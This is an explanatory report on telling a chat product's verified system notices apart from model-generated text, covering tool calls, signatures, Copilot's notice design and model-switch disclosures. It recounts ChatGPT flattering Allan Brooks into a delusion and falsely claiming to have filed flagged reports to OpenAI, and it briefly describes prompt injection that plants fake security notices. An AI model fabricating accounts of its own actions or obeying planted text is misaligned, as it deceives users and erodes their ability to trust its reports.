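# Letting users tell verified system statements apart from model-generated text

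## How a chat product mixes its own notices with the model's text

A chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot combines a language model, which generates text, with ordinary software that stores the conversation, saves files, sends emails and draws the screen. Both produce text that the user sees. The message "File saved" may come from the software, which holds a record of the file, or from the model, which generated those words because they fitted the conversation. The two look much the same on many screens. The source matters when someone acts on the text, for example by closing a laptop on an unsaved report or ringing a helpline number.

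A *system statement* is a message that the product's software issues from a fact it has recorded. *Model text* is anything the language model generates, including statements about the product and the model's own actions. The *renderer* is the part of the product that controls how output looks on the screen. A *verified mark* is a badge, colour, position or label that shows the user that something about a statement passed a check.

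### One request, from message to screen

Suppose a user has a report open in a chat and types "email this to Ana". The model cannot do it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on Claude, is blunt on the point: "The model never runs anything on its own." What a model can produce is a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, which the software may then carry out. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. For Ana's email they run like this:

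1. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, among them `send_email`.
2. The model returns a tool call: `send_email`, with Ana's address and the body of the message.
3. The software runs its own code with those inputs. A mail server accepts the email, and the software logs the time, 14:02.
4. The software sends the model a second request, which contains the result.
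5. The model writes a reply: "I've sent it to Ana."

The renderer then displays the reply, along with the notice "Sent 14:02" if the developer has built one. The software takes the notice from its log.

The two sentences agree but rest on different evidence. "Sent 14:02" comes from the log entry in step 3. The model writes "I've sent it" in step 5, and its only information about the event is the result the software returned in step 4. OpenAI lets developers choose the form of that result, such as structured data, an error code or plain text, and the model interprets it. Anthropic says Claude receives only the description and result of a developer's tool, never its code. So if a tool returns "OK" as soon as an email joins a queue, the model may well write "I've sent it" while the email is still waiting.

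Step 2 isn't guaranteed to happen either. By default, a model can skip calling tools and still write the sentence in step 5. Developers can force a call through a setting, but a forced call can still fail. If the mail server is down, properly built software has no log entry of a sent email and doesn't show "Sent 14:02", but the model can still write "I've sent it".

The system statement shows only that a mail server accepted a message at 14:02. Ana may not have read it, and it may have gone to the wrong Ana, because the model supplied the address.

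Many products probably show no system statement for such an action, because the simplest design omits it. The sample program in OpenAI's guide, which fetches a horoscope, ends by printing the model's reply. An email program that copies this pattern has the result of the send at step 3, but it passes that result to the model and shows the user only the model's paraphrase. The guide's example of a finished reply puts two city temperatures and "I've sent that email to Bob" in one sentence.

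According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can find out what the product has stored about them by opening the saved memories in their settings or by asking ChatGPT. The settings page draws on the stored data, while the chat reply is text the model generates about that data. The reply may be accurate, but users can check it only on the settings page. However, OpenAI describes a newer "memory summary" as a high-level view that can omit details, and the "Sources" list that sometimes appears under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

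### The other "system message"

Developers already use a similar phrase, "system message", for something else. In Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, it means the instructions that a developer sends to the model to steer its replies. Microsoft also calls them the "metaprompt" or "system prompt". Users of the finished product do not normally see these instructions, and they are not system statements in the sense used here.

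Microsoft's worked example shows how easily users could confuse a product's own notices with the model's text. It instructs a customer service model for a fictional shop, Contoso Electronics, to answer questions it can't answer from its information with "I don't have that information" and a support address. Although a person at the shop chose those words, they are still model text when they appear, because the model determines whether and when to produce them and can reword them or leave them out. Microsoft warns that adversarial prompts can bypass such instructions. Similarly, an instruction like "never say an email has gone out unless the tool confirms it" will likely make false confirmations rarer, but the confirmations that still appear are model text, not records of what the tool did.

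### How model text comes to look like a notice

Models commonly format their replies in Markdown, a notation in which ordinary characters stand for styling. Two asterisks on either side make a word bold, and a "greater than" sign at the start of a line makes a quote box. PatternFly's *Chatbot messages*, the documentation for an open-source kit of interface parts, describes a typical renderer. It passes the content of every message through a Markdown converter, which turns the text into the kit's own text and code-block components. Model text therefore arrives on the screen in the product's house style. Fewer than forty typed characters give this:

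> **✓ Sent** · 14:02 · ana@example.com

That line can appear even if there was no tool call, log entry or email. The model can generate the tick as ordinary text, along with any emoji that a product might use as a status icon.

Accurate information from the software can also make the model text next to it seem more credible. PatternFly shows a date and time with each message by default. The time is correct for the message, but next to "I've sent it to Ana", 14:02 looks like the time the item was sent.

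The labels already used in chat products do little to help users tell system notices from the model's text, because designers made them to distinguish people from machines. PatternFly puts an "AI" label on every chatbot message. Microsoft recommends a similar indicator to developers who build for Teams, its workplace chat program, so that users understand a message was produced by AI "and not by a human". MITRE's *Clearly distinguish user messages from chatbot messages*, part of an accessibility playbook, suggests using opposite sides of the screen and different colours, names and profile pictures. It also suggests asking test users how easily they can tell their own messages from the chatbot's.

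PatternFly's kit requires every message to have one of two roles, "user" or "bot". A developer who wants "Sent 14:02" to appear as a message in the conversation has to give it the "bot" role, which adds an "AI" label even though no model wrote the text. If everything the product shows has the same label, users can't use it to tell which parts to rely on.

### Three claims inside "verified"

A product might try to fix this by putting a tick on its real notices and calling them verified. "Verified" can mean that the product's software issued the statement, that nobody altered it on the way, or that it is true. Cryptography can show who issued a statement and whether anyone altered it, but not whether it is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital documents, states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

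A scam from April 2025 shows that a valid signature doesn't make a message true. Mail systems such as Google's add a signature called DKIM to outgoing email, which lets the receiving system check which domain signed it and whether the signed parts have changed. In *Phishers abuse Google sites and DKIM replay to send fake emails*, Slavin explains that the attackers put their own message in a name field that one of Google's automatic security alerts repeats. Google's system then generated and signed an alert containing the false message. The attackers forwarded it to their targets with the signature intact, and Gmail displayed it as signed by accounts.google.com. Google had issued the signed text and nobody had altered it, but the text was false and directed readers to a fake support page. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reported that the email passed Google's security filters and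 that Google says it has since shut the mechanism down.

Power BI, Microsoft's data-reporting service, has had the same weakness. Its sharing feature lets a user add a note to the notification email, and emailexpert's *A Real Microsoft Email Is Being Used for a Scam* describes scammers who used that note to send their own text from a real Microsoft address.

In both cases, a trustworthy sender used a template with a blank that an outsider filled in. Chat notices have blanks too. If the model names a file "Refund approved by bank.pdf" and the software reports "Saved: Refund approved by bank.pdf", the notice is genuine and the file exists, but the model wrote the part that a worried customer will read.

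### Hashes and signatures

Three tools check who issued a record and whether it was altered. A toy version of each can be worked out by hand, using the record "Ana 14:02" as an example.

A *hash* is a short value that anyone can compute from a message by a fixed public recipe. Suppose the recipe is to count A as 1, B as 2 and so on, then add up the letters and digits. "Ana" gives 1 + 14 + 1 and "14:02" gives 1 + 4 + 0 + 2, so the hash is 23. Changing the time to 14:03 makes it 24. Changing it to 14:20 would leave this toy hash at 23, but with real hash functions it is impractical to find two messages with the same hash. Because anyone can compute a hash, a forger who alters the record can compute a new one to match. A hash therefore helps only a reader who got the original value from a source the forger could not tamper with.

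A *shared-key signature*, which cryptographers call a message authentication code, adds a secret to the calculation. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, 1997) sets out the standard construction for two parties who hold the same key. Suppose the secret is the word "fig", whose letters add up to 6 + 9 + 7, or 22. Adding it to the record gives a tag of 45. Anyone who knows the word can recompute the tag and will notice if the time has changed, while anyone who doesn't should be unable to produce a matching tag. In this toy version, anyone can find the secret's value by subtracting 23 from 45, a weakness that HMAC avoids by running the key and message through a real hash function. Only holders of the key can check the tag, and any of them could also have made it, so the code cannot prove who created the message, as TechTarget's *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?* points out. This makes it suitable for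 two servers inside one company, but not for a customer who wants to show a third party what the company told them.

*Public-key signatures* use a private key to sign and a public key to verify, according to the definitions that NIST's *digital signature* collects from US government standards. For example, if the private key is 27 and the public key is the pair 3 and 55, the product signs the hash 23 by raising it to the power 27, dividing by 55 and keeping the remainder, which is 12. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 12 to get 1,728 and dividing by 55. The remainder is 23, which matches the record's hash. If someone had changed the time to 14:03, the record's hash would be 24 and the check would fail. Real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, because the private key is easy to work out from a number as small as 55.

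Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. An impostor could publish a key under the company's name, so MITRE's *Message Authentication* recommends that a certification authority confirm the owner of each public key.

Signatures add little to an ordinary chat screen when one company's software records a fact, sends it over an encrypted connection and displays it. They are more useful when a statement leaves the product, as with receipts, which are signed records of what an AI agent did. A model without access to the key cannot produce a valid signature except by copying one, but it can write "signature valid" in bold, followed by a convincing row of random characters, so software has to check the signature wherever one is used.

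### Four ways of going wrong

The most complete deception is a web page or browser add-on that imitates the chat product and displays whatever notices its maker likes. The genuine renderer never runs, so the maker can copy any special colour or badge that the real product uses. Any defence has to come from the *frame*, the part of a window that only the program itself can draw, such as a browser's address bar. Outside material can fill the *content area*, so nothing shown there can serve as a defence.

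In *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants text in material that a real product's model reads, such as an email or web page. The model then follows the text as an instruction, for instance to end its summary with an urgent security notice. Developers can accidentally make this easier. Microsoft warns that when developers mix their own instructions with user input, filtering systems struggle to tell the two apart, which helps both direct and indirect injection.

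A model can also copy a trusted format with no attacker involved. Status lines and confirmation boxes are common in the kind of text that models learn from, and a product adds more examples when it feeds its own notices back to the model as part of the conversation. Model text that copies the wording or look of a system statement is *mimicry*, whether or not someone induced it, and the user sees the same thing either way. The renderer can limit mimicry by reserving a design that Markdown can't produce for system statements and displaying all model text in a different one.

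The model can still make unfounded claims about the system in plain prose. If it writes "I've sent it to Ana" without making a tool call, the renderer can't catch the claim because the text doesn't imitate a badge or box. The only visible clue is that no "Sent 14:02" appears, which helps only users who know that the product normally shows one. ChatGPT made this kind of false claim when it promised Allan Brooks that it would report their conversation to OpenAI.

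## ChatGPT's false promise to report a conversation to OpenAI

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. Over the next three weeks ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming consequences for computer security. When he realised that this was false, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so, but it had no way to send a report.

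Much of the detail comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, in which Brooks's lawyers set out his case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. It quotes the chats at length, but its claims about motives and blame are allegations. The other main source is Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years. He read the transcripts, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025.

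### Three weeks in May

According to the complaint, the trouble started when Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT flattered him by calling this "incredibly insightful". It named his theory "chronoarithmics", reported simulations that supposedly confirmed it, and told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments.

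Brooks was skeptical enough to ask ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It said it wasn't, and offered as evidence that he had already "cracked 1024-bit keys".

ChatGPT then helped Brooks write warnings to bodies including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. When nobody replied, it told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. He eventually described his discoveries to Google's Gemini chatbot, which rated the chance that they were true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

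### The promised report

Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory and later wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". He asked it to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another conversation, it wrote that his expressions of distress automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also triggered the flag manually.

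Then Brooks typed "Prove to me you're self reporting". The reply, which the complaint quotes, began "Here's exactly where things stand" and said that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". It described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident", listed five categories of harm, and ended by saying that OpenAI's teams would review the session manually.

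Adler asked OpenAI whether its chatbots had gained the ability to report conversations to the company, and it told him they had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler also found ChatGPT cannot see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

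ChatGPT invented the manual report. An automatic flag might have existed, but ChatGPT had no information about it and could only have been right by luck. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that nothing had happened, but Adler's finding can't rule out an automatic flag.

An automatic flag was at least technically possible. OpenAI had developed and publicly released classifiers, programs that label text, to detect chatbot behaviour that can reinforce delusions. Adler ran them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers marked about 86% of those messages as showing unwavering agreement and about 91% as affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between conversations, so these figures don't describe the whole three weeks. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to spot the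 problem but hadn't connected their results to the rest of its safety process.

### Why asking for proof could not work

Asking for evidence, normally a sensible way to test a claim, failed here because ChatGPT wrote the evidence too. ChatGPT had access to the conversation, in which a distressed man was demanding confirmation, but not to OpenAI's review queue, so it had the same information whether or not a report existed.

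Probability makes the problem easy to see. Evidence should change someone's belief in proportion to how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if a report exists ÷ chance of this reply if none exists)

Suppose Brooks initially thought there was a 20% chance of a real report, or odds of 1 to 4. If ChatGPT would confidently confirm the report 95% of the time whether or not it was real, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Now suppose OpenAI emails a case number after 90% of real reports, and such an email arrives 1% of the time without one, perhaps from a scammer. The fraction is then 90, so the odds become 90 to 4, or about a 96% chance of a real report. These figures are invented, but any reply that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however detailed it is.

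A ticket number in the chat wouldn't have shown that a report existed, because ChatGPT could have made one up as easily as it made up the severity rating. Asking again didn't help either, because ChatGPT added details that made the story more convincing without connecting it to any record.

If OpenAI had given ChatGPT a working report tool, ChatGPT's reply would have depended partly on what the tool returned, and would have been some evidence of whether the conversation had been reported. But Brooks had no way of knowing whether such a tool existed, and a reply based on a real result would have looked the same to him as one based on nothing.

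The only useful answer ChatGPT could have given was that it had no way to file a report. That answer wouldn't have been proof either, but it would have sent Brooks directly to OpenAI instead of leaving him to think the matter was being handled.

Gemini, Google's chatbot, had helped with the mathematics because it could judge the theory without the weeks of praise that had built up in the ChatGPT conversation. It couldn't have determined whether ChatGPT had reported that conversation, because only OpenAI's staff or software could check OpenAI's records.

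### Why Adler still wondered

Adler knew how ChatGPT worked and understood as he read that it couldn't do what it said. But he told Nolan it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left.

Adler's doubt was reasonable. He had announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, four months before the conversation, and knew the product only as it was when he worked there. OpenAI could have added a reporting tool since then, and users don't normally see which tools a model has. Unless the product displays something when the model uses a tool, even an outside expert can't tell whether the model has a new ability or is falsely claiming one.

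Adler asked OpenAI, since that was the only way to settle the question. As a former employee, he had a better chance of getting a straight answer than most users would.

### What happened when Brooks wrote to support

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team himself to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered full transcripts. According to the complaint, he received automated responses and needed several emails to reach a person. That person wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and pointed to a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards.

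Adler, who also examined the correspondence, judged it more harshly. Nolan reports that Adler considered the replies largely generic or misdirected and thought support had failed to escalate the case to Trust and Safety. According to Landymore, one message explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for Brooks. The two accounts can both be right, since support could reply sympathetically without escalating the case. If Adler is right, neither ChatGPT nor support got the case to the Trust and Safety team, but only ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was already there.

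### The lawsuit

Brooks's lawyers are from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Brooks's complaint alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic (prone to flatter and agree), knowing this would cause depression and psychosis in some users. It also alleges that OpenAI could have flagged his messages for human review, but that its systems for doing so either failed or were never applied to conversations like his. Brooks seeks damages and a court order to protect other users.

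OpenAI commented on Adler's findings in October 2025, before the November lawsuits. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks. The statement did not address the invented reports.

One argument in the complaint relies on model-generated text, as Brooks did when he believed ChatGPT's promise. After he broke free, ChatGPT wrote him an apology that listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies. The lawyers take this as a sign that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his situation. But a model can produce such a list from what the user has typed and any memories the product has saved. Establishing whether anyone at OpenAI knew requires evidence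 from the company's logs and staff.

### What a real confirmation would have contained

Suppose that ChatGPT had offered a working report function in May 2025. Once the software had stored Brooks's report, it could have issued a system statement like this invented one:

> Report received · 24 May 2025, 23:15 · Case 48213 · 212 messages sent to Trust and Safety · Not yet reviewed

The case number matters most because Brooks could have checked it outside the chat, either with a support agent or on a page of his account settings that the model can't write to. The words "Not yet reviewed" would keep him from assuming that someone had read the report just because it had been delivered. The model also couldn't add its own text to the notice, so a phrase like "high-severity incident" could appear there only if OpenAI's software or staff had assigned that rating.

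ChatGPT's actual reply mixed several claims, each of which would need a different record behind it.

| What ChatGPT claimed | What could have supported it |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation is logged in full | A storage record showing which messages OpenAI kept |
| Critical flags have been submitted | An entry in the moderation system, with a time and a source |
| It is marked for human review | A place in a review queue, with a case number |
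| Safety teams will review it manually | No record yet, since this is a prediction; a later notice could say that someone had opened the case |

The first claim may even have been true in a trivial sense, because chat products store conversations so that users can return to them.

Brooks saw no such notice. But its absence, like a missing "Sent 14:02", would alert only users who expected a notice, and few people report conversations often enough to know what a confirmation looks like. Even a user who noticed the absence couldn't tell whether the report had failed, the notice was late, or the product never showed one.

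A product's software could instead scan replies for claims about reporting, check them against its own log, and display "No report has been sent from this conversation" when the log contains no report. The scan would miss some claims and would sometimes interrupt a short story in which a character files a report, but it would reach users who don't know what to look for.

### Reporting and support in 2026

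Brooks's experience was extreme, but other users have encountered similar claims. Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They looked for messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, for instance by implying access, actions or commitments that were implausible for a chatbot. All 19 people saw a chatbot misrepresent either its abilities or its sentience.

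The study can't show how common false claims about ability are, because it relied on a model to label 391,562 messages, and the model's labels were unreliable for this category. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model's agreement with the majority view of human raters was 0.08. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.45. They were researchers who knew the definitions, although they saw just three earlier messages for context. If they often disagreed about whether a chatbot was overstating what it could do, an ordinary user in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to judge this much more reliably.

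A milder case appeared in October 2026, when *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was sending people with technical problems to 404 Media, Koebler's news outlet. One man in Russia had lost access to 13 years of photos and videos when Instagram suspended his account. ChatGPT suggested that he contact journalists, named 404 Media and drafted the email, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026). That advice is less clearly false than the headline suggests, since contacting a journalist is sometimes a sensible last resort. The outlet had received dozens of messages that looked AI-generated, but its staff examined only a few of the chats behind them, so the frequency is unknown. Koebler says, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that people turn to ChatGPT because large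 technology companies make it impossible to reach a human.

An assistant can file a real report if its developer gives it a tool to do so. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* directs people who have problems with the company's products to a separate chat window on its help site. A virtual assistant answers first, and a human agent may join if it can't resolve the issue. "A person will look at this" could therefore be true in that window, though it was baseless when ChatGPT said it in May 2025.

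The user's evidence in the help window is that a human eventually replies, but it can be hard to tell whether a reply came from a human. In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, Iglovikov (2026) describes contacting support when he couldn't activate the six months of free ChatGPT Pro that OpenAI had approved him for. He had to judge from the style of the replies who was handling his ticket, and he concluded that it was an AI agent because it lost track of the exchange, recited the programme's documentation and kept returning to the same template.

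## A separate speaker for the system: notices in Microsoft Copilot

Iglovikov could judge only by the style of the replies. A chat product can spare its users some of that guesswork by making messages from its own software look different from the model's replies. *System Messages* (2026), a design framework for Microsoft Copilot, defines a system message as anything in the chat that comes from neither the user nor Copilot. Such a message never has Copilot's avatar, a chat bubble or a "Copilot" label, and it should read as a neutral fact.

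### Four kinds of message

| Category | What it covers | Example | Appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation | A completed action that changed something | Saved as **Research Assistant** | A line of text with a small icon |
| State change | The start or end of a session, mode or day | Screen sharing ended | A divider across the chat |
| Notice | Who can see or use the conversation | **Mona Kane** shared this chat with you | A banner at the top, or a line with an icon |
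| Feedback | A request for a rating | How is Copilot performing? | A bordered card with buttons |

An action gets a confirmation only if it would matter to someone who comes back to the conversation the next day. Saving an agent (a customised assistant that the user can call up again) meets this test. Copying a reply produces only a "toast", a small pop-up that soon disappears. Confirmations stay in the chat permanently, at the point where the action happened, so the conversation also serves as a partial log.

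Some of these messages report things the model would have trouble reporting itself. When a user presses stop, the model can't add that it stopped. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read in full, the model can't list the parts that were left out. The framework provides the message "Stopped responding" for the first case and "Earlier messages in this chat are no longer in context" for the second.

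However, the framework's flowchart leaves the model to report the results of many actions. The question of whether Copilot is performing an action and showing the result comes before the question of whether an action has completed. If the answer to the earlier question is yes, the outcome counts as "chat output" and belongs in the conversation as Copilot's own. This rule covers generating a document or editing a slide. It would probably also cover emailing a report to Ana, although a user needs a system notice such as "Sent 14:02" for that kind of action. Even saving an agent is hard to classify when the user asks for it in the chat. The document reports that none of its 16 test scenarios was ambiguous, but whoever wrote it also chose and sorted the scenarios, and it describes no test with users.

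### Who wrote the framework

The document has no named author. Its footer labels it a Microsoft Copilot design specification, but it is hosted on Vercel, a service open to anyone, rather than on a Microsoft domain. A Copilot designer may have written it, but an outsider with a Copilot account could have too, since the seven existing features it reviews all appear on users' screens. Without more evidence, it can only be treated as a proposal, not as Microsoft's policy.

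Microsoft's published guidance partly agrees with the framework. *Handoffs*, which covers moving work from a chat into another app, also uses the term "system message". It asks designers to write these messages in the third person and report what Copilot did and where, as in "Copilot created a presentation in PowerPoint." Referring to Copilot by name implies that someone other than Copilot is speaking. But Microsoft wants full, conversational sentences, while the framework prefers fragments such as "Saved as Research Assistant".

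The two also differ on what should be a system message. Microsoft's examples report work that Copilot did, while the framework would mostly leave that reporting to Copilot. Microsoft's choice is better for users, because a model can falsely claim to have done such work. Microsoft also uses these messages in pairs, one in the chat and one in the app that receives the work. A user who finds the matching message in PowerPoint has evidence from outside the chat. The guidance covers wording and placement but doesn't require the software to have a record of the event before it displays the message.

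Microsoft does not always separate announcements of results from the assistant. In its advice to developers who build their own agents, Microsoft describes the agent itself notifying the user when a long task finishes.

### "Saved as agent"

The framework's review of Copilot criticizes one confirmation, which appeared as an ordinary chat reply, with an avatar and bubble, when a user saved a reply as an agent. According to the review, this makes Copilot appear to be telling the user what happened. The review recommends instead showing a tick, the words "Saved as" with the agent's name, and perhaps an "Undo" link.

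Even accurate save confirmations could mislead people under the old design, because someone who had seen ten of them in Copilot's bubble might trust an eleventh confirmation that the model had made up.

In the framework's mock-up of the new design, Copilot still replies "I've set up Research Assistant for you", and the notice appears below that reply. The user can therefore compare the two statements, but either can be missing.

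| Copilot's sentence | Software's notice | What the user should conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The software saved the agent |
| No | Yes | The software saved the agent, and Copilot's silence doesn't matter |
| Yes | No | The agent may not exist, so look for it in the list of agents |
| No | No | Nothing suggests a save, but check the list before trying again, to avoid a duplicate |

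When a notice appears alongside Copilot's reply, the notice is evidence only that the agent was saved. It doesn't support the claim in Copilot's mock-up reply that the agent can help with literature reviews and citation management. If Copilot apologised for failing to save the agent while a genuine notice reported a save, the user should believe the notice.

A claim with no notice is the hardest to interpret, because the meaning of a missing notice depends on how consistently the product shows them. Suppose Copilot tells users 1,000 times that it has saved an agent, and is right 900 times. If the software shows a notice after 99% of real saves and never after a false claim, 9 real saves and 100 false claims will lack a notice. The chance that an unconfirmed save is real is then 9 in 109, or about 8%. If the software shows notices after only half of real saves, 450 real saves will lack one,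 and the chance rises to 450 in 550, or about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a missing notice is a poor warning of a false claim when the product shows notices inconsistently. The framework's rule that confirmations appear immediately and never disappear would help if every team working on Copilot followed it.

### One voice or two

A week after the date on the framework, a Copilot user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the product was inserting prompts into conversations in the assistant's tone (Cindy-Loo, 2026, *Unsolicited Adaptive Prompting in Copilot*). Some prompts came at the end of a reply and others inside quoted text, and not all were phrased as questions. Cindy-Loo, who described relying on precise conversational boundaries, found it taxing to work out which words were the assistant's, and asked for a visible way to tell them apart from the prompts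 and a way to turn the prompts off.

Nobody confirmed that Copilot's software had inserted anything. A forum moderator replied that moderators had no access to the systems involved. The model may have written the prompts itself, since chatbots often end a reply by suggesting what to do next, but Cindy-Loo couldn't tell from the screen whether it had.

Asking Copilot might not have helped either. If software adds a line to the screen but not to the conversation it sends the model, the model can only guess where that line came from. Sending the model every notice would fix this, but it would also give the model more examples to imitate. The framework covers how notices look, but not whether Copilot can read them.

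Voice assistants have a similar problem. Amazon's Alexa runs "skills", small apps that mostly come from other companies, and in 2019 it used the same voice for them as for its own functions. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people using recorded conversations with Amazon's own functions, other companies' skills and malicious skills they had built. In one clip, a bedtime-story skill asked for the user's name, and the survey asked who now knew it. The correct answer was both Amazon and the skill's developer.

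Participants often couldn't tell outside skills from Alexa's own functions, even after the survey had explained the difference. Frequent users were more likely to mistake an outside skill for part of Alexa. Major and colleagues partly blame the voice that skills share with Alexa. Their participants were students and online workers who probably knew more about technology than most people, though they judged clips instead of using their own devices.

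Older experiments suggest that people would treat a second voice as a second speaker. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and colleagues tested whether experienced computer users would apply social rules to computers. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* reports that they did. For instance, participants considered praise of others more valid than self-praise, and they treated different voices as distinct agents. If the same holds for chat, a notice that seems to come from someone else should be more convincing than the assistant vouching for its own work.

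The second speaker can have this effect without being independent. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, had 40 people listen to five positive reviews of a book, read either by five synthetic voices or by one. Those who heard five voices rated the book more highly and expected the public to like it more. The effects persisted in a second experiment, also with 40 people. One computer can produce all five voices, and one model can likewise write both a claim and a line that seems to confirm it.

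These results may not carry over fully to a chat window, because a line of grey text with a small icon is a much weaker cue than a voice. Nass told Stanford University News Service in 1992 that people respond to a computer's voice as if a specific human were talking to them.

### Asking a model its name

The framework's confirmations include "Regenerated with GPT-4", which gives users a fact they often ask the model for. The software has to choose a model before it can send a request, so it can record which one answered. The model has no such record, so it can only repeat a name its developer put in its instructions or produce one from what it learned in training.

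Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. They used developer interfaces rather than chat products, where hidden instructions may supply the name. Only 20 of the 250 answers, or 8%, gave the exact model. Another 56.4% were right but incomplete, for example naming only the company or model family. The remaining 35.6% were wrong, and most of those named a different company's model.

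The wrong answers were often consistent. All ten times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5. Only two of the 25 models ever gave their exact names, and both did so every time. Getting the same name each time therefore doesn't show that the name is correct.

Models did better at naming their family in an earlier test. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four models that reason at length before answering. The models named the right family in 314 trials but never gave their exact model name. That could be enough for a user who wants to know which company made the model, but not for one who suspects that the product has swapped one Claude model for another.

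In the forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had selected Claude Opus, but the model kept identifying itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user argued that such a confident and consistent answer couldn't be simple confusion and asked whether the tool was switching models. It might have been, but the model's answer was almost no evidence either way, and Google could have settled the question by checking its records.

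### Telling users about a switch

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a ChatGPT conversation to a different model when the topic became sensitive or emotional. The Decoder reported that users got no notification. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked".

That puts the disclosure in model text, and the system may have switched models by the time the user asks. Turley explained that the system chose a model separately for each message. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, gets an oddly stiff reply and then asks "Which model is this?" The second message is not emotional, so the usual model may answer it and correctly give its own name. The user would wrongly conclude that the same model had written the stiff reply. To say which model did write it, ChatGPT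 would need a record of the model used for each earlier message. A label on every reply would show this without the user having to ask.

OpenAI later planned to show notices throughout Codex, its coding tool, when security checks rerouted a user's request. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the plan.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. Classifiers check each request, and when they flag one about a risky topic such as hacking, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

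But Anthropic didn't tell users when one safeguard, for requests about developing advanced AI models, took effect. It had disclosed the safeguard only in a 319-page safety document, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. AI researchers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, with a spokesperson saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

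Accounts differ on what the silent safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a switch to a less capable model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a document in which Anthropic said it would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. If the safeguard weakened Fable 5's own answers, a label reading "Fable 5" would have been accurate, but the user would still have been misled because the label would not have shown that Anthropic was limiting the model.

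According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users currently see a notice that the model has changed and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it, and the model menu stays on the new model. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic needs an accurate record of which model wrote each reply anyway, because it charges for the reply at that model's rate.

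Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same signs for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The exact model name matters because Claude switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for some biology requests and to Opus 4.8 for some hacking requests, and a label that read only "Opus" would hide both changes.

A user may still not understand why the switch happened. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it added a classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A switch notice is therefore good evidence of which model answered, but it does little to show that the user asked for something dangerous.

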